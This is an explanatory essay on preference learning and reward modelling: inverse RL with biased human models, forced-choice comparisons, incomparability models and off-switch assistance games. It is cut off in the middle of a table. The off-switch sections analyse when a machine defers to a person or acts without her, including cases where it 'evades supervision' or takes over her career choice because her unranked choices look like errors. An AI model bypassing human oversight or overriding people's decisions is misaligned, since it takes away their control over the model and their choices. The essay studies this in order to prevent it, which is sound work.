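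When a machine infers someone's preferences from their behaviour, assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A machine that assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again.

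### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of assuming one. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they needed some assumptions, and they considered three:

- The person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar situations.
- She is close to optimal.
- The machine knows what she wants in some tasks.

The first is not enough on its own, because someone who consistently maximises R behaves exactly like someone who consistently minimises −R. Adding either of the others lets us tell the two apart.

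With the third assumption, the machine first trains a neural network to imitate how she plans in tasks where it knows her reward function. It then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the reward function in new tasks until the network's output matches her behaviour. With the second assumption, it starts from a network that plans almost optimally and adjusts the network and the reward function together.

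Shah and colleagues tested both methods in small grid worlds on simulated people, some of whom were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Learning the planner gave better results than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the resulting loss in performance was far larger than the gain from learning the bias. They concluded that machines would need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

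Better networks may well have reduced that drawback since 2019, but they cannot remove the need for the assumptions. The first assumption is demanding. Researchers can tell a machine what a subject wants in an experiment by paying her for points, but she may plan quite differently when she chooses a career.

### How wrong can the model be?

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much errors in the model affect the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that certain small errors in the model can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under some further conditions, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

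The bad case can arise when someone rarely chooses one of the options. With β = 1, someone who picks B once in a thousand choices values A about 6.9 units more than B. If she picks B once in a million choices, the difference is 13.8. The inferred difference doubles even though the rate at which she picks B changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which errors in the model of human behaviour are harmless. The noisy-rational model is fairly robust if the machine only needs to find the best action. A machine using this model always infers that the most frequent action in a state is the best one, so it is right whenever people choose the best action most often, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. The smoker and the coffee drinker do not meet this condition. In later work, Skalse and Abate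 concluded that even mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward function as a whole.

Even a perfect model of the planner leaves some ambiguity. Shehab and colleagues give a formula for all the reward functions that produce the same noisy-rational policy when β = 1:

r<sub>t</sub>(s, a) = ln π<sub>t</sub>(a | s) + ν<sub>t</sub>(s) − γE[ν<sub>t+1</sub>(s′)].

Here π<sub>t</sub>(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s at time t, and ν<sub>t</sub>(s) is the value to her of being in state s from then on. Her behaviour doesn't constrain ν, which only has to be zero at the end, so infinitely many reward functions fit what she does. If ν is zero everywhere, her reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that she takes it, much as in the second degenerate explanation of the coffee drinker. Shehab and colleagues choose among the reward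 functions by simplicity, for example by looking for the one that changes least often over time. This rule is reasonable for a robot's task, but a person's tastes need not follow it.

### People who are still learning

Most of these methods treat a person's way of choosing as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. A predictor observes what she watches but not how much she enjoys it, and has to estimate her reward function R* from her choices as she makes them.

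In their first model, the viewer is a no-regret learner. If a* is the best action and a<sub>t</sub> is what she does at time t, her total loss after T choices has a limit f(T):

Σ<sub>t</sub> (R*(a*) − R*(a<sub>t</sub>)) ≤ f(T),

where f(T) grows more slowly than T, so her average loss shrinks towards zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one guarantee and one impossibility:

- A predictor who always assumes that her latest choice is the best one loses at most 1 + f(T) in total. If she loses at most 100 units over 10,000 films, the predictor loses at most 101. When she acts in several different states, the 1 becomes the number of states.
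- No predictor can guarantee an accurate estimate of the whole reward function. For any method, there is some no-regret learner for whom the total error grows in proportion to T, so the average error never disappears.

A viewer who has settled on thrillers no longer reveals how much she likes anything else. She would watch thrillers whether she liked comedies almost as much or hated them.

In the second model, her estimates of the rewards converge to the truth, but she keeps choosing with noise. Her mistakes help the predictor, because she will pick comedies more often if they are nearly as good. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the largest error in the predictor's estimates, using a method that converts how often she makes each choice into a reward. They only conjecture similar bounds for predicting her best action and for matching her noisy policy. The method also needs to be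 given β and a fixed total for the rewards, so it assumes an answer to the problem of separating preference from competence.

### Combining imperfect examples

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) drop the noisy-rational formula. Instead, they require a declared limit ε on how far each observed person's behaviour falls short of optimal. They keep every reward function under which each person's behaviour is within that person's limit.

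Suppose three routes have rewards that add up to 1. One driver always takes route B, and the declared limit on how far its reward falls below the best route's is 0.1, so no route can be worth more than R(B) + 0.1. A second driver always takes route A, with a limit of 0.2, so no route can be worth more than R(A) + 0.2. Each new driver can only shrink the set of possible reward functions.

Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error by the most that the truly best behaviour could lose under any reward function still in the set. If the declared limits are correct, they prove that:

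- the error is at most the distance between the best behaviour and some mixture of the observed behaviours, plus the same mixture of their limits;
- the error can also be small when nobody comes close to the best behaviour, provided that the demonstrators' different shortcomings rule out every badly wrong reward function.

They also construct cases in which the first bound can be made arbitrarily small, while a standard noisy-rational method and a ranking-based method still have a fixed error.

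The result depends on the declared limits. If the true rewards of the routes are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first driver loses 0.3 by taking B. Her declared limit of 0.1 rules out the true rewards, and later drivers' choices cannot restore them. The limits are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because someone has to judge how competent each driver is before knowing what she wants.

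A small error also does not mean the machine has learned much. A reward function that rewards all three routes equally always remains in the set, because it makes every route optimal, including the best one. Kim and colleagues therefore add rules for choosing a more informative reward function.

### One reward function?

Nearly all of these methods assume that a person has one reward function and that the difficulty is finding it. Evans and colleagues add biases and false beliefs to a single utility function. Rawat and Rust note that both econometric choice models and inverse reinforcement learning assume that people maximise an expected reward. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a theorem about choosing the right planner and reward function, but do not question whether a right pair exists.

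Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the film viewer's enjoyment of each kind of film is fixed from the start and that she gradually discovers it. If she instead forms her tastes by watching, her early choices are not mistaken estimates of R*, because there was no R* to estimate.

Kim and colleagues' set of reward functions represents the observer's uncertainty about a person's preferences, although it resembles a multi-utility set, which represents gaps in the preferences themselves. A machine designed to infer a single ranking will treat her varying choices as noise around that ranking. If she has no such ranking, a better model of her biases will not correct the error.

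## What does a machine learn when people must choose between options they cannot rank?

Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can demonstrate the task. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip using a simulated robot's limbs, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore had people compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips. They used the answers to train a reward model, which gives every output a single number, and then trained the robot to score highly. Training the backflip took about an hour of a person's time.

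Developers now train chatbots in a similar way, with pairs of written responses instead of clips. The method works well when people prefer one of the two. If an annotator cannot rank them but has to pick one, the reward model can learn a ranking that nobody holds.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It is the noisy-rational formula for two options, with β = 1 and the scores r(y) and r(z) of two responses in place of rewards:

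P(y ≻ z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

The developers start with a neural network that produces arbitrary scores, and adjust it to reduce the loss:

loss = −Σ ln P(chosen ≻ rejected),

where the sum covers every comparison in the data. Suppose the network scores y two points above z, so that it predicts y with a probability of 88 per cent. If the annotator picked y, this comparison adds 0.13 to the loss. If she picked z, it adds 2.13, and training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well.

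A model that gives each response a single score assumes completeness, because it has to rank every pair or call it a tie. The formula that turns scores into choice probabilities also restricts how strong the preferences can be relative to one another. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an exact condition for when scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities. The condition implies that odds must multiply. If people choose X over Y at odds of 3 to 1, and Y over Z at 2 to 1, they must choose X over Z at 6 to 1.

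### One clear preference and two gaps

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has lost his job. Response A is thorough but blunt, and response B is kind but vague. Response A+ is A with a spelling mistake corrected. Annotators pick A+ over A 98 per cent of the time. They cannot rank B against either version of A, so they split evenly when they have to choose.

These answers violate the condition on odds. The odds of A+ over B and of B over A are both 1 to 1, so the odds of A+ over A should also be 1 to 1, but they are 49 to 1.

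Training produces scores anyway. Suppose the data contain 100 comparisons of each pair. With the best-fitting scores, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number: 148 for A+, 100 for B and 52 for A. B won exactly half of its comparisons, so its score must lie halfway between the other two. If A's score is 0 and A+'s score is r, A's wins then give:

100 / (1 + exp(r)) + 100 / (1 + exp(r/2)) = 52.

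The solution is r ≈ 1.44, so B scores about 0.72. The resulting predictions are as follows:

| Comparison | People's choices | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 98% | 81% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 67% |
| B over A | 50% | 67% |

The model's scores understate the one clear preference and imply two others that people don't have. If a chatbot trained to maximise these scores could give the man only A or B, it would always choose B, although people have no preference between them.

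B outscores A only because the developers included A+, an improved version of A, but no improved version of B. A lost nearly all its comparisons with A+, which lowered its score. If the developers had corrected a mistake in B instead, A would have outscored B by the same margin.

More data on the same pairs would not help. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no set of scores fits the choices, training finds the scores whose predictions are closest to those choices, by a standard measure of distance between probabilities. Pairs that appear more often get more weight. With ten times as many comparisons of A+ and A, the model would predict that people choose A+ over A 95 per cent of the time, which is nearly right. But it would also predict that they choose A+ over B, and B over A, 81 per cent of the time.

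Replacing Bradley and Terry's formula with another would not solve the problem either, as long as each response gets one score and an even split means equal scores. B would then need the same score as both A and A+, so A and A+ would need the same score as each other.

Developers are also unlikely to notice the problem in their data. According to *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses to a prompt, so developers can't see when people split evenly on a particular pair. Even if they could, they might attribute the split to carelessness. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show that when someone has to choose between options she cannot rank, her choices look like those of someone with a complete ranking who makes random mistakes.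 Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects fit this description, since they contradicted themselves more often when they had to choose.

### What annotators may answer

People in the 2017 experiment could choose one of the two clips, say the clips were equally good, or say they were unable to compare them. Christiano and colleagues recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and left the "unable to compare" answers out of the data.

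Neither treatment solves the problem in the chatbot example. If annotators call B equal to A and to A+, the half votes add up to the same totals as coin tosses, and training produces the same scores. If they say they cannot compare B with either, only the comparisons of A+ and A remain. The model then learns that preference correctly, but these data do not determine B's score. The model will still give B a score, based on how it scored similar responses.

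Leaving these answers out can also waste people's time. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. An answer of "unable to compare" adds nothing to the data, so the predictions may continue to differ on that pair and similar ones.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon write that the annotator "is always forced to choose". This describes the data that some recent methods use, but not the 2017 experiment. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), people judge either response 1 or response 2 to be better in each comparison. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses pairs of reports in which annotators preferred one and rejected the other.

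Both methods train a model to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging a response. They reward a rubric if it scores the response people preferred above the other one. A rubric is easier to inspect than a bare number, but it still has to put one of the two responses first, even when the annotator had no ranking.

*MatrixReward* (2026) allows ties, though its judge is an AI model. The judge compares two responses on each criterion separately and answers "A", "B" or "TIE". It could therefore record that A is more thorough and B is kinder, which is more informative than an overall verdict. But each criterion has an importance weight between 1 and 3, and such weights set an exchange rate between thoroughness and kindness that people may not have.

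These are research papers, so they are weak evidence about which answers the large AI companies accept from their own annotators. They show that researchers in 2026 still train models on human comparisons that allow only two answers.

One recent test suggests that the treatment of ties matters little, but it did not include options that people cannot rank. *RENEW* (2026) trained models to predict what happens next in three simple puzzle environments. A program supplied the preferences, except when two predictions were equally accurate. The choice between leaving these pairs out and giving each prediction half a vote made a small difference, which varied from one puzzle to another. Half a vote each was the correct label because the tied predictions were equal by the program's standard, but it is not correct for responses that people cannot rank.

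### Models with ties

Statisticians developed models with a third answer long ago. In Davidson's model from 1970, δ is the difference between two scores, and a number ν measures how readily people call a tie:

- P(first is better) = exp(δ/2) / D
- P(second is better) = exp(−δ/2) / D
- P(tie) = ν / D

D is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1. A tie is most likely when the scores are equal and becomes less likely as the difference between them grows.

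Suppose annotators answer "tie" whenever they compare B with A or A+. Davidson's model fits these answers much better than Bradley and Terry's. Its best fit predicts A+ over A about 92 per cent of the time, and a tie about 96 per cent of the time for each of the other two pairs. It does this by placing B halfway between A and A+, close enough to tie with each, while A and A+ are too far apart to tie.

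This works only for a single improvement. Let A++ be A+ with another mistake corrected, and suppose people clearly prefer each version to the one before it but cannot rank any of them against B. B must then be within tying distance of both A and A++, so A and A++ are at most two tying distances apart. At least one of the two corrections must therefore be small enough to count as a tie, which contradicts people's clear preference for both.

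Tie models fail here because they treat every tie as a close call. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon distinguish a person who cannot tell two similar options apart from one who sees the differences clearly but cannot weigh them against each other. Tie models suit only the first case, but some researchers use them for both. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), for example, describes the Davidson model and a similar one by Rao and Kupper as ways to handle "ties (abstentions)", and gives ties and abstentions the same code.

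### A separate answer for gaps

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people give four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. Their model gives each option several scores, one for each consideration, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. With two considerations, let δ<sub>1</sub> and δ<sub>2</sub> be the differences between the options. Each answer then has a weight:

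| Answer | Weight |
|---|---|
| First is better | exp((δ<sub>1</sub> + δ<sub>2</sub>)/2) |
| Second is better | exp(−(δ<sub>1</sub> + δ<sub>2</sub>)/2) |
| Equal | exp(α) |
| Incomparable | exp(γ\|δ<sub>1</sub> − δ<sub>2</sub>\|/√2 + β) |

The probability of an answer is its weight divided by the sum of all four weights. The numbers α and β measure how readily the person calls options equal or incomparable, and γ measures how strongly she reacts to a conflict between the considerations. With only one consideration and no "incomparable" answer, the model reduces to Davidson's. Removing the "equal" answer as well gives Bradley and Terry's model.

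This model can represent the chatbot example. Suppose A scores (0, 0), A+ scores (5, 5) and B scores (10, −10), with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1. The model then predicts that people choose A+ over A 98 per cent of the time, and that they call B incomparable with A, and with A+, more than 99 per cent of the time. The model can also represent further improvements to A, because B can score far above every version of A on one dimension and far below it on the other.

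Such a model is harder to train. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the difference between two scores, so it has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that no model of this kind can have a convex loss for all four answers. "Incomparable" should be likely when the differences are (10, −10) and when they are (−10, 10), but not at the midpoint, (0, 0), where the options are equal. The loss for an "incomparable" answer is therefore low at both of those points and high between them. Training may settle in the wrong valley, and Drago and colleagues' bound on the resulting error includes a part that more data does not remove and that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers.

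Comparisons also give only partial information about the considerations behind a gap. With two considerations, the model can recover the scores, but not which consideration is which or how large the conflicts between them are. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores predict the same answers. The sum of an option's scores is always recoverable, but a developer who trained a system to maximise this sum would again be using a single ranking.

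The paper's results are theoretical, illustrated with a small grid world. They assume that the developer knows the number of considerations and that people answer "incomparable" because those considerations conflict. An annotator who gives this answer because the question is unclear would give the model misleading data.

### Learning from choice sets

Another approach is to let people choose more than one option. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, imagine a customer called Alice who looks at several laptops and keeps every one she cannot rule out. She may care about speed and weight without having a rate of exchange between them. The method learns a set of utility functions from what she keeps and what she rejects, using two rules:

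1. If she keeps two laptops, neither is better than the other on every function.
2. If she rejects a laptop, at least one that she kept is better than it on every function.

She does not have to say which of the laptops she kept is better than the rejected one.

To allow for mistakes, the method replaces these rules with probabilities. Let q(x, y) be the probability that x seems better than y on every function:

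q(x, y) = Φ((u<sub>1</sub>(x) − u<sub>1</sub>(y))/σ) × … × Φ((u<sub>d</sub>(x) − u<sub>d</sub>(y))/σ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. σ measures how noisy her judgements are. Each pair of options x and y she keeps contributes 1 − q(x, y) − q(y, x) to the likelihood of her choices. Each option z she rejects contributes 1 minus the product of (1 − q(x, z)) over all the options x she keeps. The method searches for functions that make this likelihood high.

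In the earlier example, the bank job A scores (10, 2), the improved bank job A+ scores (11, 3) and the library job B scores (4, 9). Suppose a woman keeps A+ and B, and rejects A. With σ = 0.5, A+ seems better than A on each function with a probability of 0.977, and so on both with a probability of about 0.955. Neither A+ nor B has any real chance of seeming better than the other on both, so the likelihood of her choice is about 0.955. No single utility function would make this choice as likely under the same rules, because a single function always puts one of the two kept options first if they differ at all.

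Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga use a form of cross-validation to estimate how many functions are needed to model a person's choices, so nobody has to list that person's considerations in advance. In their simulations, the method outperformed earlier ones, including a neural network based on the same idea.

It has two limitations. First, it assumes that no two options are exactly equal, so it treats every pair she keeps as a gap. But Gerasimou found that many people are indifferent between some gift cards, and would therefore keep both. Second, choices between outcomes that are certain reveal only how each function orders the options, which is not enough to compare lotteries.

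### Allowing cycles

Other methods give up the single ranking because no scores can reproduce preferences that form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that this holds for any reward model, whatever formula connects the scores to the choices. The paper also notes that a majority vote among just three annotators with different rankings can produce a cycle, much as the adviser's three daily rankings of meeting places did.

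Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and co-authors proposed in 2023, replaces the scores with a model that directly predicts which of two responses people will prefer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that the method treats alignment as a game between two players. Each player submits a response, and the one whose response people prefer wins. The goal of training is an equilibrium, in which neither player could win more often by changing strategy.

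In a simple version of this game based on the chatbot example, a player who sometimes submits A is vulnerable to an opponent who submits A+. But A+, B and any random mixture of the two are in equilibrium, since each wins half the time against an opponent who also chooses from A+ and B. The system therefore never gives the blunt reply with the spelling mistake when the corrected one is available, and it does not need to rank the corrected one against B. Maximality gives the same result for a set of utility functions.

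The method can do this regardless of why people split evenly on B. But it needs a good estimate for every pair, and it cannot use a person's other answers to fill in the missing ones. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) illustrates this limitation with a simulated person who compares combinations of temperature and humidity. After 130 comparisons, a model that assumed a single utility function predicted 95 per cent of her other choices correctly. Two ordinary classifiers, which allowed cycles, predicted 86 and 85 per cent. The simulated person did have a single utility function, so the test favoured the model that assumed one.

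The tutorial advises against allowing cyclic preferences by default. It recommends modelling the likely causes of a person's apparent irrationality, such as noise, differences too small to notice and multiple utilities. This is good advice for learning from one person, since there is little evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences. But a group's preferences can be cyclic even when each member's are consistent.

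### One person's gap or several people's disagreement?

Developers usually pool the answers of many annotators, and disagreement between people can then produce the same data as people being unable to rank the options. Suppose everyone prefers A+ to A. In one group, nobody can rank B against either, so everyone picks at random when B is one of the options. In another group, half the people rank B first and the other half rank it last. Both groups split evenly on A against B and on A+ against B, so a reward model trained on either group will learn the same scores.

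In the second group, when there is equal data on every pair, the reward model's scores rank the responses by how many comparisons they won, as if each win were a vote. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this kind of training as a possible "hidden social welfare function", meaning a rule for combining different people's interests that nobody openly chose.

Siththaranjan and co-authors proposed distributional preference learning in 2023 to reveal such differences. Their method estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single one. It can fit the chatbot example by giving A and A+ narrow ranges and B a wide one that extends far above and below both. The wide range is a useful warning that people disagree about B or are undecided about it, but it does not show which.

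The method also assigns uncertainty to each response, but a gap is a relation between two responses. Let B+ be B with a spelling mistake corrected. If B and B+ both have very wide ranges, and the model treats their scores as independent, it will predict that people often choose B over B+, when in fact hardly anyone would.

To separate a gap from disagreement, developers need several answers from the same person. Suppose each member of the two groups compares all three pairs, and those with gaps pick at random each time. Their answers would then fall into these patterns:

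| Pattern of answers | Everyone has a gap | People disagree |
|---|---|---|
| B beats both A and A+ | 25% | 50% |
| B loses to both | 25% | 50% |
| B beats A but loses to A+ | 25% | 0% |
| B beats A+ but loses to A | 25% | 0% |

From RLHF to Direct Alignment reports a related result by Qin and colleagues that when annotators differ, choices between pairs cannot identify the types of annotator, and rankings of at least three responses are necessary. The percentages in the table assume that people who cannot rank two options pick afresh each time. Someone who remembers choosing B over A+ may also choose B over A to be consistent, and would then appear to have a ranking. Developers could ask her again on another day, or let her answer that she cannot rank the two.

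If people disagree about A+ and B, the man who lost his job may well have a firm preference, and the chatbot could find out by asking whether he wants practical advice or sympathy. If nearly everyone cannot rank the two, he probably can't either, and asking him to choose may not produce an answer.

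## How should an assistant act when the person has no preference?

An assistant is little help if it asks before every step, but if it never asks, it will sometimes do things the person would have stopped. Researchers study this trade-off with assistance games, which model a machine that aims to maximise a person's utility when only she knows what that utility is. Asking is valuable in these models because she knows which option she prefers, but if she has a preferential gap between the options, she has no preference to report.

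### The off-switch game

The simplest assistance game comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A machine is considering an action, such as booking a flight for someone, and has three options:

1. Act at once, which gives her no chance to stop it.
2. Defer, by telling her the plan and waiting. She then either lets the machine go ahead or switches it off.
3. Switch itself off, which has a utility of 0.

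Suppose the machine gives a 60 per cent probability that the booking is worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent probability that it is worth −10. If the machine books at once, the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it defers to her and she never makes mistakes, she allows a good booking and stops a bad one, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine never loses by deferring to a person who always decides correctly, and that it gains whenever it is uncertain whether an action would be good or bad for her. They compare this to a standard theorem that free information never lowers a decision-maker's expected utility, since the person's decision shows whether the action is good.

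People do make mistakes, however. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

At e = 0.1, deferring is worth 5, still much better than booking at once. At e = 0.4, it is worth 2, so it has no advantage. At e = 0.5, her choice is no better than a coin toss and deferring is worth only 1, so the machine does better to act alone.

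The machine's uncertainty matters just as much. If it is sure the booking is worth 10, it expects 10 from acting and 10 × (1 − e) from deferring, so even a small chance e that the person errs is a reason not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

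A designer cannot solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be unable to tell which action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when the machine had more actions to choose from.

### Learning from her choices first

In the original game, the machine's beliefs about the person are given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the machine forms these beliefs. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to a player without it. Here the person's message is a list of her preferences between pairs of options. The machine uses the list to estimate her utility function, then compares a new option x with the status quo o.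 It can implement x, leave o in place, or defer to her.

Benavoli and colleagues give the full analysis in the later paper that also criticises forced choices in training data. With a single utility function, they prove four results:

| | Machine is certain of her utilities | Machine is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She never errs | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
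| She sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on how uncertain the machine is and how often she errs |

If the machine is certain and she sometimes errs, deferring sometimes yields x and sometimes o, which is worse on average than always taking the better one. If the machine is uncertain and she never errs, deferring always yields whichever option is better for her. The expected value of deferring is then at least as high as that of always choosing x or always choosing o, just as 6 is more than 2 in the flight example.

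If people make mistakes, a machine will defer to them only if it keeps track of its uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not use a model that gives only a best estimate of each utility, as an ordinary neural network does. They ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine learned from 30 noisy preferences. A machine that kept only its best estimate never deferred. Three methods that kept a range of plausible utility functions made broadly similar decisions to one another, even though two of them only approximated that range.

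The paper describes a machine as avoiding human supervision if it does not defer. That description is fair when the machine implements x without asking, but less fair when the machine changes nothing.

Asking also takes the person's time. If answering a question lowers her utility by c, deferring in the flight example is worth 6 − 10e − c. Even if she never errs, the machine should ask only if c is less than 4. A machine that is certain of her utilities should never ask, because it would take her time and learn nothing.

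These results assume that the person has the information she needs to judge the plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption. In one example, a person asks a machine to delete some files. Only she knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the machine knows which version its code works on. Running incompatible code can crash her computer. The paper shows that the best joint plan can require the machine not to ask her in some cases, even though she is perfectly rational. Benavoli and colleagues accept that their guarantees also fail if the person and the machine have different beliefs about the world.

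### When a gap looks like a mistake

A person who never errs can still look error-prone if she has to choose between options she cannot rank. Benavoli and colleagues prove this for someone with two utility functions. When she has to choose, she gives the first function a weight of w and the second 1 − w, then picks the option with the higher total. She has no settled weight, so w varies from one choice to the next around an average t, with a standard deviation of τ. Let d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub> be the amounts by which x beats y on the two functions. Then:

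P(she picks x) ≈ Φ((td<sub>1</sub> + (1 − t)d<sub>2</sub>) / (τ|d<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>2</sub>|)),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. This has the same form as a standard model of a person who has one utility function and makes random errors. The numerator is the difference in utility, and the denominator measures how noisy her choices are.

In the earlier example, the bank job A scores (10, 2), the improved bank job A+ scores (11, 3) and the library job B scores (4, 9). With t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, she always picks A+ over A, because A+ is better on both functions and so scores higher under any weight. She picks B over A, and A+ over B, each about 65 per cent of the time.

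A machine that assumes a single utility function will conclude that B is half a unit better than A for her and that she gets this comparison wrong 35 per cent of the time. If it expects her to be equally unreliable about a new proposal with the same odds as the flight example, deferring is worth 6 − 3.5 = 2.5, slightly more than the 2 from acting alone. If her choices split evenly, deferring is worth only 1 and the machine acts without her, even though she has made no mistakes in either case.

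Benavoli and colleagues conclude that if a person has to make such choices, a machine that is certain of her utilities will always evade her supervision. If the machine is uncertain, her apparent errors weaken the case for deferring to her, by an amount that depends on how the machine estimates those errors.

Suppose the assistant uses one error rate, e, for all her choices. If a share g of them involve gaps in her preferences and she picks at random in those, about half of these picks will look like errors, so e = g/2 and deferring is worth 6 − 5g. With g at about 0.03, as in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment with simple gambles, deferring is worth 5.85. It loses its whole advantage only at g = 0.8, so gaps would have to be extremely common to matter much.

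A machine that estimates a separate error rate for each kind of choice can do worse. It will find that she chooses reliably between brands of coffee but almost at random between careers, so it will let her choose her coffee but choose her career for her.

The usual noisy-rational model would not predict this, because it implies that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. But higher stakes alone don't close gaps in a person's preferences. If all the scores in the job example were ten times as large, the formula would give the same percentages.

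Taking over such a decision could harm her even though she prefers neither option. The machine could apply the high error rate to other career decisions where she does have a clear preference, such as her refusal to move abroad. It would also deprive her of the chance to form a preference by thinking about the choice.

### A remedy with several utility functions

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting a person report that she cannot rank two options, and having the machine learn a set of utility functions. With n questions about pairs of options, there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible sets of forced answers, but 3<sup>n</sup> if she can also keep both options. They prove that answering honestly is her best strategy when the machine maximises her utility, but a forced choice between options she can't rank doesn't offer her an honest answer.

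In the revised game, each outcome has a list of utilities instead of a single number, and one action dominates another if it scores higher on every utility in the list. The analysis assumes that the person follows Bewley's rule, which means she keeps the status quo unless the new option dominates it. Suppose she has the office job C, which scores (6, 5), and the machine proposes the bank job, which scores (10, 2). Neither job dominates the other, so she has a preference gap, and if the machine asks, she keeps C.

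Benavoli and colleagues state that if she never errs, no other action dominates deferring, whether or not the machine is certain of her utilities. This is weaker than the original result that deferring is optimal. If the machine moves her to the bank without asking, she gets (10, 2) instead of (6, 5), and neither outcome dominates the other. Dominance alone therefore doesn't require the machine to ask. As a sensible precaution, they add a separate rule that the machine stays undecided and takes no action when the actions are incomparable.

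The result for an uncertain machine also appears to need a restriction. Suppose the machine knows that a proposal involves a trade-off but not which way it goes: compared with the status quo, it is equally likely to score (10, −2) or (−2, 10). She has a preferential gap in either case, so if the machine asks, she keeps what she has and gains (0, 0). If it acts without asking, the expected gain is (4, 4). Acting is therefore better than deferring on both functions, even though she would not have preferred the proposal in either case.

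The proof doesn't account for this because it applies the inequality from the single-function game to each function separately. That inequality depends on her always ending up with the higher value, but if she keeps the status quo, she gives up the gain of 10 on one function to avoid the loss of 2 on the other.

This is the conflict behind Lederman's Negative Dominance. Someone who accepts his principle can say that the machine should not act, because the person prefers none of the possible results. Someone who accepts expected multi-utility must either say that it should act or find another reason for it to ask her. A good reason is that people may care about making such decisions themselves, and none of the utilities in the game includes that concern.

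So the remedy solves the first problem, since the machine no longer treats gaps in her preferences as errors, but it may not make the machine leave hard choices to her. Benavoli and colleagues expect such a machine to defer more often in practice, because several utility functions are harder to estimate than one, which leaves the machine more uncertain.

### Can a machine recognise a hard choice?

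A machine has to recognise a gap in a person's preferences before it can treat it differently from a preference. Wang calls this the Identification Problem and argues that the two usual methods for pursuing several objectives fail to solve it. The first method gives each objective a weight and adds up the results, which ranks every pair of options and so cannot represent gaps. The second lists the Pareto set, which contains every option that no other option beats on all the objectives.

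Suppose an assistant is planning a holiday and scores each option for savings and architecture. The last two columns show the total when savings get a weight of 0.5 or 0.65 and architecture gets the rest:

| Option | Savings | Architecture | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Barcelona | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.05 |
| Airport hotel | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 5.85 |

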